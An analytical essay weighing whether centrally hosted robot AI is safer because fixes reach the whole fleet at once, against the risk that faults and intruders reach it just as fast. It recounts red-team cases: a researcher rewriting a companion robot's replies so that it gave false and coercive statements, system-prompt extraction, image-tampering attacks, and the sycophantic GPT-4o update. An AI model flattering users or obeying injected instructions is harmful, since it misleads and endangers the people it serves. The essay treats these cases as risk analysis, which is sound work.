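# Whether centrally hosted robot AI is safer because flaws can be fixed fleet-wide at once

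## Where a robot's AI runs and who can change it

Many newer robots use a large AI model to make decisions. The model can run on a computer inside the robot (on-device) or on a provider's servers (hosted). With a hosted model, the robot sends its camera images over a network and the server sends back instructions, and one provider can do this for thousands of robots. Some engineers and companies prefer hosting because it gives a robot more computing power than it can carry. The safety argument for hosting is that a provider can correct a flaw once, on its own servers, and every robot benefits immediately. The argument against is that a mistake or an intruder on those servers reaches every robot just as quickly.

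Suppose 10,000 household robots use the same model, and the company behind it learns that the model mishandles hot pans. If the model runs on the company's servers, an engineer can change it there, and each robot's behaviour changes the next time it contacts the server. If each robot stores its own copy, the company has to update 10,000 machines, some of them switched off or out of reach of a network. But if the engineer's correction is wrong and makes the robots drop pans they used to hold, all 10,000 robots using the hosted model start dropping pans that afternoon. With separate copies, the company might learn of the problem when only a few hundred robots have the update.

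### The models

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are stored in a large file. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and anyone who can replace the file on a robot can change how the robot behaves.

Robots of this kind commonly use two sorts of model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and instructions into movements, which it outputs as a stream of numbers for the robot's motors. An embodied reasoning model, which outputs text, interprets the scene and plans the task but leaves the movements to a VLA. Google DeepMind makes both. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the reasoning model takes a person's request, observes the room, works out the steps, calls on the VLA to carry them out, and tracks progress until the task is finished.

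Either model could cause a mistake with the pan. The reasoning model might choose a bad place to put it, such as a plastic chopping board. Or the plan might be fine, but the VLA might close the gripper on the rim instead of the handle. The models are in separate files, which may be on different computers, so a company that can fix its reasoning model in minutes may still have no quick way to fix the VLA.

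### Why planning can wait for a network and movement usually cannot

The two jobs run at very different speeds. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, calls them the planning layer and the action layer. The planning layer produces a new plan a few times a second at most. The action layer keeps following the previous plan until the new one is ready, so a late plan does little harm. The action layer sends commands to the motors hundreds of times a second and can't tolerate similar delays.

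*Helix*, a model from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, has a slow part with 7 billion parameters (the individual weights) that updates its reading of the scene seven to nine times a second. Its fast part has 80 million parameters and issues commands 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. A later version adds a third, faster part for balance and coordination, which runs 1,000 times a second according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Chiam and colleagues assume a network round trip of 10 milliseconds when the server is close to the robots. That is as long as two cycles of Helix's fast part or ten of the balance network, not counting the server's computing time.

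*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that delay matters because a reply from the cloud describes the scene when the camera captured it, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. The delay also varies from moment to moment (engineers call this jitter), and networks sometimes lose data altogether.

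Even at modest speeds, a robot controlled from the cloud has little time for network delay. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a two-armed robot whose VLA runs on a cloud server and must complete ten cycles a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and moving images through the robot's standard software takes another 6 to 18, which leaves 2 milliseconds for the network in the worst case. Faster camera software cuts the image handling to between 1.5 and 3 milliseconds and leaves at least 17 for the network, which is enough only on a good connection.

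Engineers can still control a robot's movement over a network by having the model predict a short run of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. The first Gemini Robotics model used this method, with most of the VLA running in the cloud and a small decoder running on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a delay of about 250 milliseconds from camera image to action chunk, yet the robot still received 50 commands a second. The company Physical Intelligence went further by training its VLA π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. *π0.7* (2026) describes chunks of 50 steps, which cover one second of movement on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps and then switches to a new chunk.

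Chunks keep the motion smooth, but they do little to help the robot react quickly. A child's hand moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, and until a new chunk arrives, the robot with the pan is following a plan made before the hand moved. A local safeguard, such as a fast controller or a force limit, has to handle that case.

It is less clear how much the delay affects performance in practice. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) had two small robot arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The arms used π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and the team ran the task twenty times on each of several computers. The arms succeeded 80% of the time with the model on an A100, a data-centre chip, over a nearly ideal connection, and equally often with it on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's current computer for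 robots. On the older Jetson Orin they succeeded 30% of the time, because each chunk took about 440 milliseconds to compute and the arms ran out of movements and jerked.

The team then moved the model to a desktop workstation and added a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way. Success fell from 80% to 70%, and a faster chip brought it back to 80%. If those tests also had twenty runs each, the drop amounts to two more failures, too few to support a firm conclusion. A navigation test under the same delay deserves more attention because failure there means a collision. A small wheeled robot had to turn a corner and avoid an obstacle missing from its map. It succeeded every time on the ideal connection and 80% of the time on the slower one. Still, the largest loss in the study came from a slow chip on the robot, with no network involved. A slow chip and a slow network cause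 the same problem, which is that the robot's next movement arrives too late.

### Why large models leave the robot

The first reason to run a robot's AI remotely is that onboard computers have limited memory and processing power. Pohland and colleagues needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to run mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation together, but the Orin onboard computer they tested has 32. The Thor, another onboard computer, has 128, but Chiam and colleagues put its computing power at roughly a fourteenth that of a B300, one of Nvidia's current data-centre chips. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter Nvidia model that generates video of what it predicts will happen and derives its actions from that video, needs two large data-centre chips to run in real time.

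Such a chip is impractical to mount on a robot. According to Chiam and colleagues, it draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a whole humanoid draws a few hundred watts in normal motion from a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours. The chip alone would empty that battery in about an hour and a half. Even computers made for robots shorten the battery life of smaller machines. Pohland and colleagues estimate that moving all the computation off a Stretch 3, a $25,000 mobile robot with one arm, would let it run several hours longer on each charge.

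Central hosting can also save money, because several robots can share a server, while a chip inside a robot sits idle whenever the robot does. The saving depends heavily on the model. Chiam and colleagues found that one B300 could serve seven robots running DreamZero without any of them stalling. They also calculated that a shared chip has to serve about seven robots before it uses a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot than a chip in every machine, so sharing roughly breaks even on silicon for a model that heavy. Sharing works better for lighter VLAs, because a server can process requests from several robots together.

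Which models can run on the robot itself is also changing. *PhyAI* (2026) reports that its software, which runs robot models faster on existing hardware, cut one model's response time on a Thor from 156 milliseconds to 56. With gains like this, a model that needs a server this year may fit on the robot next year, or its developers may use the gain to run a bigger model instead.

### Who can change it

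The safety argument for central hosting depends on whether one party can change the model on every robot, which is a separate question from where the model runs. A factory can run a robot's model on a server in its own building, from its own copy of the weights. The developer may then be unable to change the model, even though it runs outside the robot. A manufacturer can also put a model inside every robot it sells and keep the ability to replace it over the internet.

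A central channel is any path through which one party can change or command many robots. Examples include model servers, the servers that send out updates, and the account systems through which owners control their robots. A fleet is all the robots that one central channel can reach. Most cases fit one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a repair requires | What an attacker must reach | What happens when the connection drops |
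|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The provider changes the model on its servers | The provider's servers or accounts for the whole fleet; one robot's connection for that robot | The robot loses the model and needs a local fallback |
| Centrally updated on-device | The maker sends out new weights, and each robot downloads and installs them | The update system for the whole fleet; one robot for that robot | The robot keeps working on its last version, and repairs wait |
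| On-device with no remote updates | Someone installs new weights on each robot | Each robot separately, or the weights before anyone installs them | The model keeps working |

The fallback in the first row has to be designed. Chiam and colleagues say a robot with an off-board model needs a timer that detects late replies, a regular signal that confirms the link is alive, and a limit on how old an instruction can be before the robot ignores it. When one of these checks fails, the robot still has to do something. Stopping is the obvious choice for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but it is a worse choice for a robot holding a hot pan over someone's arm. A humanoid that stops by cutting power to its motors falls over.

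The maker of a centrally updated model (the middle row) can reach the whole fleet, as with a hosted model, and so can anyone who breaks into the maker's update system. The robots also keep working without a network, as they do with a model that nobody updates remotely, but a repair is complete only when every robot has installed it.

A robot can also fall under two rows. If its planner is hosted and its VLA is on board, the provider can change the plans centrally but may have to send out an update to change the movements. In the pan example, the provider could change the hosted planner that afternoon so that it rejects tasks with hot pans, and fix the grip later.

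### What companies have chosen

Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's current reasoning model, is the clearest example of a centrally hosted model. According to its official data sheet, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), developers need no particular hardware and use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to Google's servers. Google keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model.

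Google also offers a VLA for robots that must work without a network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that runs on the robot, outputs movements, and is available only to trusted testers. It advises developers to pair it with a reasoning model and separate low-level safety controls. It lists no update mechanism, so the second or third row could apply, depending on what Google has agreed with each tester.

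Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, using one low-power chip for the slow part of the model and another for the fast part. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer* reports that Figure updates its deployed robots over the air, though this is investor research and so a weaker source than Figure's own documents. If the report is correct, Helix runs on each robot but is updated centrally. Robots with separate computers can also run the same model, as in Figure's demonstration, where two robots with identical weights put away groceries together.

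Chiam and colleagues report that Physical Intelligence's π0.7, by contrast, runs off the robot. The 5-billion-parameter model uses a single H100, another data-centre chip. Who can change the model depends on who runs that chip. If Physical Intelligence runs the chip, π0.7 is a hosted model. A customer running its own copy of the weights on its own H100 would be in roughly the same position as Pohland and colleagues in the tape experiment, who further trained their own copy of π0.5 and ran it on hardware they controlled. If Physical Intelligence found a fault in π0.5, Pohland's team would have to apply the repair themselves.

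Chiam and colleagues expect the largest developers, including Google DeepMind and Nvidia, to lean towards heavy models in data centres, with a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. Google's latest release does not settle whether this is happening. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a new VLA on 10 November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials in Hungary and Germany in which humanoid robots sorted metal brackets. As in July, the reasoning model handled the workflow and the VLA, now Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo does not say where either model ran, so the trials are no evidence that Google has moved its main VLA onto or off the robot. In July Google was still offering a separate on-device model for robots without a reliable network, which suggests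 that the main VLA still needed one.

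## Why central hosting may be safer

When robots start hurting people, the company running them usually has to act before it knows the cause. If it hosts the model, it controls a server that every robot depends on, so it can limit the harm from there while its engineers look for the fault. The available measures take anywhere from minutes to months.

### What a host can do

The quickest step a host can take is to cut off an account. A robot needs credentials to use a hosted model, and it loses access once the host cancels them. OpenAI did this to a developer who had built a rifle that aimed and fired on spoken commands. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the device used the company's Realtime API, a hosted service, to interpret the commands. OpenAI told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had told the developer to stop before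 Futurism contacted it. Its policies forbid customers to use its services to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety. The developer still had the rifle, however, and OpenAI could not stop anyone from connecting it to a different model.

Google could close accounts on similar grounds. Google DeepMind forbids customers from using Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Using it in a household robot that handles hot pans would probably break that rule.

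Cutting off an account makes sense when one customer misuses a working model. If the model itself is faulty, the host would have to stop every robot, so it needs a narrower measure, such as a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model and rejects a single type. The company with the hot-pan problem could refuse any task that involves a pan on a lit hob. The filter would have to check the camera images as well as the wording, because a request such as "clear the cooker" doesn't mention a pan. Google's Gemini Decision 1 might be able to do this. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists it as a November 2026 release that makes fast yes-or-no decisions about text, images and video.

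Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* warns that filters and monitors of this sort are improving but still fail under attack. Most robot owners don't want to trick the filter, though, so one that a determined attacker can beat may still prevent nearly all accidents.

The host can also change the model's instructions. Hosted chatbots typically read a hidden text from the company, called the system prompt, before a user's request, and an engineer can edit it without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this text from OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after the company withdrew a faulty update. Pliny found changes that could explain the fault. If that is right, OpenAI made part of the repair by rewriting some sentences. But instructions are less dependable than a filter because the model still has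 to apply them, and a model told never to lift a hot pan may still lift a hot pan that looks cold.

An interim restriction, which limits where, when or how robots operate until a repair is ready, is firmer. One way to impose it with a hosted planner is through function calling, in which the model outputs the name of an action and the robot's own software carries it out. According to Google's changelog for the Gemini API, ER 2 supports this for physical robot actions. If "lift pan" is removed from the list of functions, and the robot's software refuses anything not on the list, the planner can't trigger that action, whatever it plans.

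The robot's developer normally writes that list, so the developer controls this measure more than Google does. Since 3 December 2026, developers have been able to add and remove functions during a conversation with Google's Gemini 4 models, according to Releasebot. The new feature does not cover Gemini 3.5 Flash, the older model ER 2 is based on.

If a recent update caused the fault, the host can go back to the earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made its chatbot model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives 25 April as the date of the update and 28 April as the start of the rollback. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected paying users to have it later on 29 April. People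 used the faulty version for up to four days, including three before the rollback began. A host could return a robot's planner to an earlier version in much the same way.

Rollback can't fix a fault that was there from the start. If every version of the model has mishandled hot pans, engineers have to collect examples of the failure, train new weights, check that the new weights haven't made something else worse, and load them onto the servers. Only the last step is faster for a hosted model. Google released its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 preview on 14 April 2026 and ER 2 on 30 July, fifteen weeks later. Those were planned releases, and an urgent repair could well be faster, but retraining a large model is unlikely to take only an afternoon.

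Retiring a model comes last because customers need time to move to another one, even though the switch itself takes moments. Google gave customers notice for two of its hosted robot models. On the day it released the ER 1.6 preview, it announced that the ER 1.5 preview would stop working on 30 April 2026, and its changelog confirms that it did. On 30 July, along with ER 2, Google announced that ER 1.6 would shut down on 31 August. The changelog has no later entry confirming that shutdown.

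Customers had 16 days' notice of the first retirement and 32 days' notice of the second. Both were planned replacements with newer models, not safety recalls. The first retirement shows that a host can withdraw a robot model from every customer on a date it chooses, but not how quickly Google would act after an accident. Google Cloud notes that requests for a retired model typically return an error, so any robot still using one would need its local fallback.

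The maker of a centrally updated on-device model can also take many of these steps. It can send out a new filter, new instructions or an older set of weights, and a small settings file may reach a connected robot in seconds. But an offline robot keeps working with the fault until it reconnects, which doesn't happen with a centrally hosted model.

### Finding rare faults

These steps only help once somebody notices the fault, and a rare fault is hard to recognise from one home. Suppose the model causes a burn once in every 100,000 hours of operation. A single robot running day and night would cause a burn about once every eleven years, and its owner would probably blame something else, such as a slippery handle. A host serving 10,000 of these robots would see a burn every ten hours on average. After three burns, its engineers could compare the records and find that all of them involved, say,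 a glass lid covered in steam.

The host has those records because the images, the requests and the model's answers all pass through its servers. With an on-device model, the records start out on separate robots, and the maker sees only what the robots upload. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described this trade-off for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who run a model on their own computers don't have to share data with its developer, which protects confidential information but also makes the model's use harder to monitor. For household robots, the data would include pictures of people's kitchens.

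Pooling the records matters as well as having many robots. If 100 companies each ran 100 of the 10,000 robots and kept their logs private, the first company to see three burns would typically do so after about 16 days. By then there would have been about 38 burns across the whole fleet, whereas pooled records would show three burns as soon as the third happened.

A host may still miss much of what happens. It can see what plan its server sent, but it can't tell that the pan fell unless the robot sends more images or the owner complains. If the host hears about only one burn in ten, about 30 people get hurt before it has three reports.

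A maker can also learn from faults across its fleet without hosting the model. The robotaxi company Zoox updates the software in its cars centrally, and in July 2026 it recalled that software because of how the cars handled heavy smoke (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). According to InternetUA's *Несподівана причина* (2026), one car drove into thick smoke from a fire on 20 June, braked hard while trying to turn away, and stopped. A remote worker had it reverse, and the emergency crew then put out cones. Zoox said it knew of no other case, yet it prepared an update for all 105 of its cars.

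One event was enough here because a robotaxi in the middle of a fire scene is hard to overlook. Pooled logs are more valuable for faults that could be mistaken for chance when they happen only once.

### What a faster rollout saves

The value of a fast rollout depends on how long detection and repair take. Let λ be the number of harmful events a fault causes per robot-hour, and N the number of robots. The exposure window runs from the fault's first appearance to its removal from the last robot. It is the sum of the time to detect the fault (Td), make a repair (Tf) and roll the repair out (Tr).

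During the first two parts all N robots have the fault, so the expected number of harmful events is λN(Td + Tf). During an even rollout, the number of faulty robots falls steadily from N to zero. On average half the fleet still has the fault over that period, which adds λN × Tr/2. The total is:

Expected harmful events = λN(Td + Tf + Tr/2)

If λ for the burns is one per 100,000 hours and N is 10,000, the fleet has one burn every ten hours, or 2.4 a day. If the company detects the fault after three burns, Td is about 30 hours. Another 12 burns occur during the five days it takes to prepare a repair, for a total of 15. If the repair then reaches every robot at once, the total stays at 15. If it takes 90 days to spread evenly through the fleet, the company should expect 108 more burns.

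| Time to make the repair | Burns with an instant rollout | Burns with a 90-day rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | about 15 | about 123 |
| 60 days | about 147 | about 255 |

The instant rollout prevents 108 burns in each row. That is 88% of the total when the repair takes five days, and 42% when engineers need 60 days to find and correct the cause. In the 60-day case, most of the remaining burns happen while the engineers are still working on the repair. A host that diagnoses faults slowly can therefore do worse than a maker of on-device models that diagnoses them quickly but takes three months to send out the repair. The best real-world evidence on repair times comes from robotaxi companies such as Waymo, whose driving software runs in the cars.

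The 90-day rollout is also a pessimistic assumption for on-device models, because real updates seldom spread evenly. Suppose that 90% of the robots install the repair over the first week and the other 10% install it gradually over the full 90 days. The rollout then adds about 18 burns instead of 108, and the total with a five-day repair is 33. That is still about twice as many burns as with hosting, compared with eight times as many in the table. A hosted rollout isn't quite instant either. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, which would add roughly one burn in this example, and a precautionary staged rollout would add more.

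An interim restriction can prevent almost as many burns as cutting the repair time from 60 days to five. If the host starts filtering out hot-pan tasks as soon as it detects the fault, and the filter catches nine in ten dangerous requests, a 60-day repair with an instant rollout leads to about 17 burns instead of 147. The drawback is that the robots won't handle pans for two months. A maker of on-device models could get much of the same benefit by sending the filter as a small update, if its robots are online to receive it.

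### Weights that nobody can recall

A host can do all this because it controls the copies of the model that robots use. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, hosts of closed models can "universally roll out fixes", while developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies or pass them on. Companies that build products on the weights also inherit the flaws.

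In its 2024 report, NTIA said that developers who publish a model's weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate how people use the model. It gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA still supported making weights widely available, and its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) called for the government to monitor open models without mandating restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. It calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, since prevention alone is not enough once the weights are public.

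These documents are mainly about deliberate misuse, where the inability to recall a model does the most damage because people who want a dangerous version will keep it. The owner of a robot that accidentally burns people wants the repair, and the difficulty is getting it to them. Publishing the weights therefore makes repairs for accidents slower and less complete, but still possible. It can even help with detection, because more outside researchers can study the model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this doesn't guarantee they will find its flaws.

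A manufacturer can also run a model on a robot without publishing it, by keeping the weights encrypted. And a host loses control of its model if someone steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### Old versions and forced replacements

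The calculation for hosting assumed that a repair reaches every robot that uses the model, but customers can often stay on an older version. For example, Google Cloud offers Gemini models under two kinds of name. A fixed name refers to one version until Google retires it. An auto-updated alias always refers to the latest stable version, so a robot that uses it can get a new model without anyone touching the robot. A careful robot company has good reason to choose the fixed name, because it tested its robot with that version.

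A provider can keep an old version available for months. Google released the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2024 and kept the first one available until 24 May 2025. If the second version had contained a safety repair, customers could have gone without it for eight months. If a fifth of the robots in the burn example went without the repair for that long, those 2,000 machines would cause about 116 burns. That is slightly more than the 108 that came from spreading an on-device update over 90 days, so hosting can lose its whole advantage if a minority of robots stay on the old version.

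The host can address this, because an old version runs only as long as the host keeps serving it. On 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had announced the change on 2 November. On 18 September, Google had said in its changelog that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice.

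A forced replacement can break a robot that worked well with the old model. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro required customers to change their software, including how it handled function calling. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model, but hosted planners also use function calling to start a robot's movements. A robot could stop halfway through a task if its software wasn't ready for such a change.

A replacement model that accepts exactly the same requests can cause trouble too. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released only in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, existing software will keep working, but Carbon may take longer on complex tasks, and Google advises customers to review how long their software waits for a reply. A robot that ignores late instructions might start rejecting plans that the old model would have delivered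 in time.

Changes in behaviour are harder to catch. Google emails two weeks' notice before it changes the version behind one of its "latest" names, but Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks Google's documentation, reports that this applies to breaking changes, a term programmers normally use for changes that stop existing code from working. A new planner that makes a robot set hot pans down on a different surface would probably not qualify, so a robot company could first learn of the change after a robot has scorched a table.

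The remedy is testing, which takes time. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* guide tells developers to move from ER 1.6 to ER 2 by changing the model's name in their requests, which takes a few seconds. But Google Cloud advises even customers in a hurry to test every mission-critical feature after a switch. A script can do most of that testing for a chatbot, but someone has to set up a robot's tests physically, for example by heating pans.

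An overlap between versions gives customers time to test, but it leaves some robots running the flawed version for longer. Google planned to keep ER 1.6 running for 32 days after it released ER 2. If the repair took five days and the customers in the burn example moved to the repaired model evenly over 32 days, the fleet would have about 53 burns, compared with 15 if the host switched everyone at once. The host could prevent many of the extra burns by blocking hot-pan tasks on the old version while customers test the new one.

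## Why central hosting may be more dangerous

A host can block hot-pan tasks on 10,000 robots within minutes because the robots follow commands from its servers. They would follow a harmful command just as quickly, whether it came from an engineer who blocked the wrong task or an intruder using the engineer's access. A robot usually can't distinguish good commands from bad ones when both come from the server it trusts.

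An engineer can release a faulty model or setting. A permissions error on the server can let one customer command another's robots. Criminals can steal an employee's login or tamper with the messages between server and robot. The company that runs the servers can also misuse them, or a government can force it to.

### Faulty changes

A slow rollout allows more deaths or burns when the update is a repair, but it protects people when the update is faulty. Suppose the company releases a new model that causes one burn every 1,000 robot-hours, a hundred times the rate in the earlier example. If the model is hosted, all 10,000 robots start using it at once and cause ten burns an hour, so the third burn comes after about 18 minutes. If each robot has its own copy and the update spreads evenly over 90 days, the third burn comes after about 36 hours, when only 167 robots have the new version.

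The total then depends on how long the company takes to react. In this example, the host can restore the old model everywhere at once. The maker of the on-device model stops its rollout immediately but needs a week to restore the old version on the robots that have the new one.

| Time from the third burn to the company's reaction | Burns with a hosted model | Burns with an on-device model |
|---|---|---|
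| 1 hour | about 13 | about 18 |
| 1 day | about 243 | about 32 |
| 3 days | about 723 | about 69 |

If the company reacts within an hour, hosting does slightly better, because the quick reversal makes up for the wide reach. If it takes a day, hosting causes more than seven times as many burns. The company would probably notice the problem sooner at ten burns an hour than at one every six hours, which favours hosting. Hosting does badly when a change causes harm everywhere without looking like a malfunction.

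One example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI took two days to conclude that something was wrong. Its engineers edited the system prompt that night and began the rollback the next day.

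Recognising the fault took longer than reversing it. The small trial hadn't revealed it because people liked the flattering answers. A robot company could make the same mistake if it tested a new model by asking owners how satisfied they were. Owners might well prefer a robot that clears the cooker faster, until it hurries past a child while carrying a hot pan. A rollback can't undo a burn, just as OpenAI's rollback couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

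CrowdStrike quickly spotted an error in one of its updates, but recovery was slow. Its security software runs deep inside Windows computers and receives frequent small files describing new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file that made the software look for a 21st value when the program had supplied only 20. Computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days.

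Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did little for those already stuck, because a computer that crashes on starting often can't download a correction. In many cases someone had to go to the machine and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said on 25 July, six days later, that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent these small files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly against new attacks. An automated checker should have caught the error, but it had a bug too. A robot company that rushes out a small filter or settings file after an accident would take a similar risk.

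CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' own computers, so it most closely resembles a robot model that runs on the device and is updated centrally. Waymo's robotaxis work this way, and one of Waymo's updates also introduced a fault. A bad hosted planner would normally leave the robot's own software intact, and the host could replace the planner without anyone touching the robot. The slow recovery is therefore stronger evidence against remote updates to on-device software than against hosting, while the 8.5 million crashes in 78 minutes are evidence against both.

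A failure on the host's servers can also leave robots without a model. Each robot then relies on its local fallback, which may work well enough in a kitchen, where one robot stops and its owner takes over. But if a hospital's delivery robots all stop in its corridors at once, the hospital has a problem it wouldn't have if they broke down one at a time.

### Outsiders with access to a whole fleet

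The most detailed public account of an outsider gaining access to a robot fleet concerns Eiliko, a companion robot made by Energize Lab. The Verge investigated it in October 2026 with Sammy Azdoufal, a security researcher who had already found that DJI's servers gave him owner-level access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums (Fortune, 2026).

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. Energize Lab's service had also analysed the conversations to work out what its users were like. It recorded that one woman had trouble trusting her family and felt isolated, which a scammer would find useful. When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", he found users asking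 about death.

The Verge then tested whether Azdoufal could access a new user's conversations. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) identifies the reporter as Sean Hollister, who bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. He asked whether it ever told anyone else what he said, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

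Azdoufal also remotely altered the memory of Hollister's Eiliko and how its language model replied. The robot started calling Hollister "Martha" and told him that his parents had died in a car crash and that the Earth was flat. When Hollister cited a teacher who disagreed, it said that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself.

Some safeguards still worked, but they did not stop an intruder from getting other bad answers. Eiliko warned against getting into a stranger's car. When Hollister asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic, which at least avoided a false claim. But in a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet, and the robot then gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

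Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once. He demonstrated the changes on one robot, with a reporter who knew about the test, so his claim about the other 68,000 is based on his understanding of the system. The claim is plausible because he could already read data from what looked like the whole fleet. According to TechSpot, Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so the article includes no account from the company of what it has repaired.

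Eiliko is a talking toy without strong arms, so an intruder could use it to frighten or mislead a child but couldn't make it pick up a hot pan. Azdoufal changed one robot's behaviour through the company's systems without going near it. An intruder with the same access to a stronger robot's hosted planner could change the robot's plans, and only safeguards on the robot itself would then limit what its arms did.

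The case also shows the risk of keeping everyone's records in one place. A host that stores the images and requests from 10,000 kitchens can recognise a rare fault after three burns, but anyone who breaks into that store can see the images and requests from all of them.

Robots that do physical work have had similar flaws. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes critical vulnerabilities across the whole fleet of Pudu Robotics, which makes restaurant serving robots, cleaning and disinfection robots, and delivery robots with mechanical arms. The pseudonymous researcher says that Pudu ignored emails about the flaws and fixed them only after its biggest customers heard about them. Pudu's central systems may have allowed a fast repair, but the robots stayed vulnerable until the company acted on the warning.

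An attacker who steals a login with access to every machine doesn't need to find a flaw in the permissions. In March 2021, intruders used an administrator's login at Verkada, a company that hosts security cameras for its customers, to access live video from about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals and prisons. Robots, unlike cameras, can hurt people directly, and many robot companies have similar accounts because their support staff need to reach customers' machines.

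Tampering with messages between the server and a robot usually affects fewer robots. Someone who takes over a household's network can interfere with that household's robot, and someone who controls a factory's network might reach every robot in the building. To reach the whole fleet, the attacker would need to tamper with messages near the host's own servers. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) says an attacker in either position could, for example, send unauthorised movement commands, or edit a warning sign out of the camera images so that the model sends the robot into a dangerous area. The second attack would be hard to diagnose because the model works perfectly and the host's logs show a sensible decision.

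*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot security, describes a similar danger on the server side, where a compromised cloud service feeds false information to the model. Researchers have published little about such attacks on robots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks, most of them on what robots perceive and how models trigger actions. Networks and the software that connects a robot's parts received much less attention. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure researchers' interest, not the likelihood of an attack. The small number of published attacks on robots' network connections is therefore weak evidence that those connections are safe.

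### The argument from uniformity

Computer security experts have had a version of this dispute. In September 2003, Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They argued that most of the world's computers ran the same operating system and so had the same weaknesses. An attacker who found one weakness could use it against nearly everyone with almost no extra work, which also made Windows the most rewarding system to attack. The damage would then come all at once, when nobody had working machines to spare.

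They added that Microsoft made the problem worse by tying its products closely together. This made the software more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and made it harder for customers to switch to other products. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

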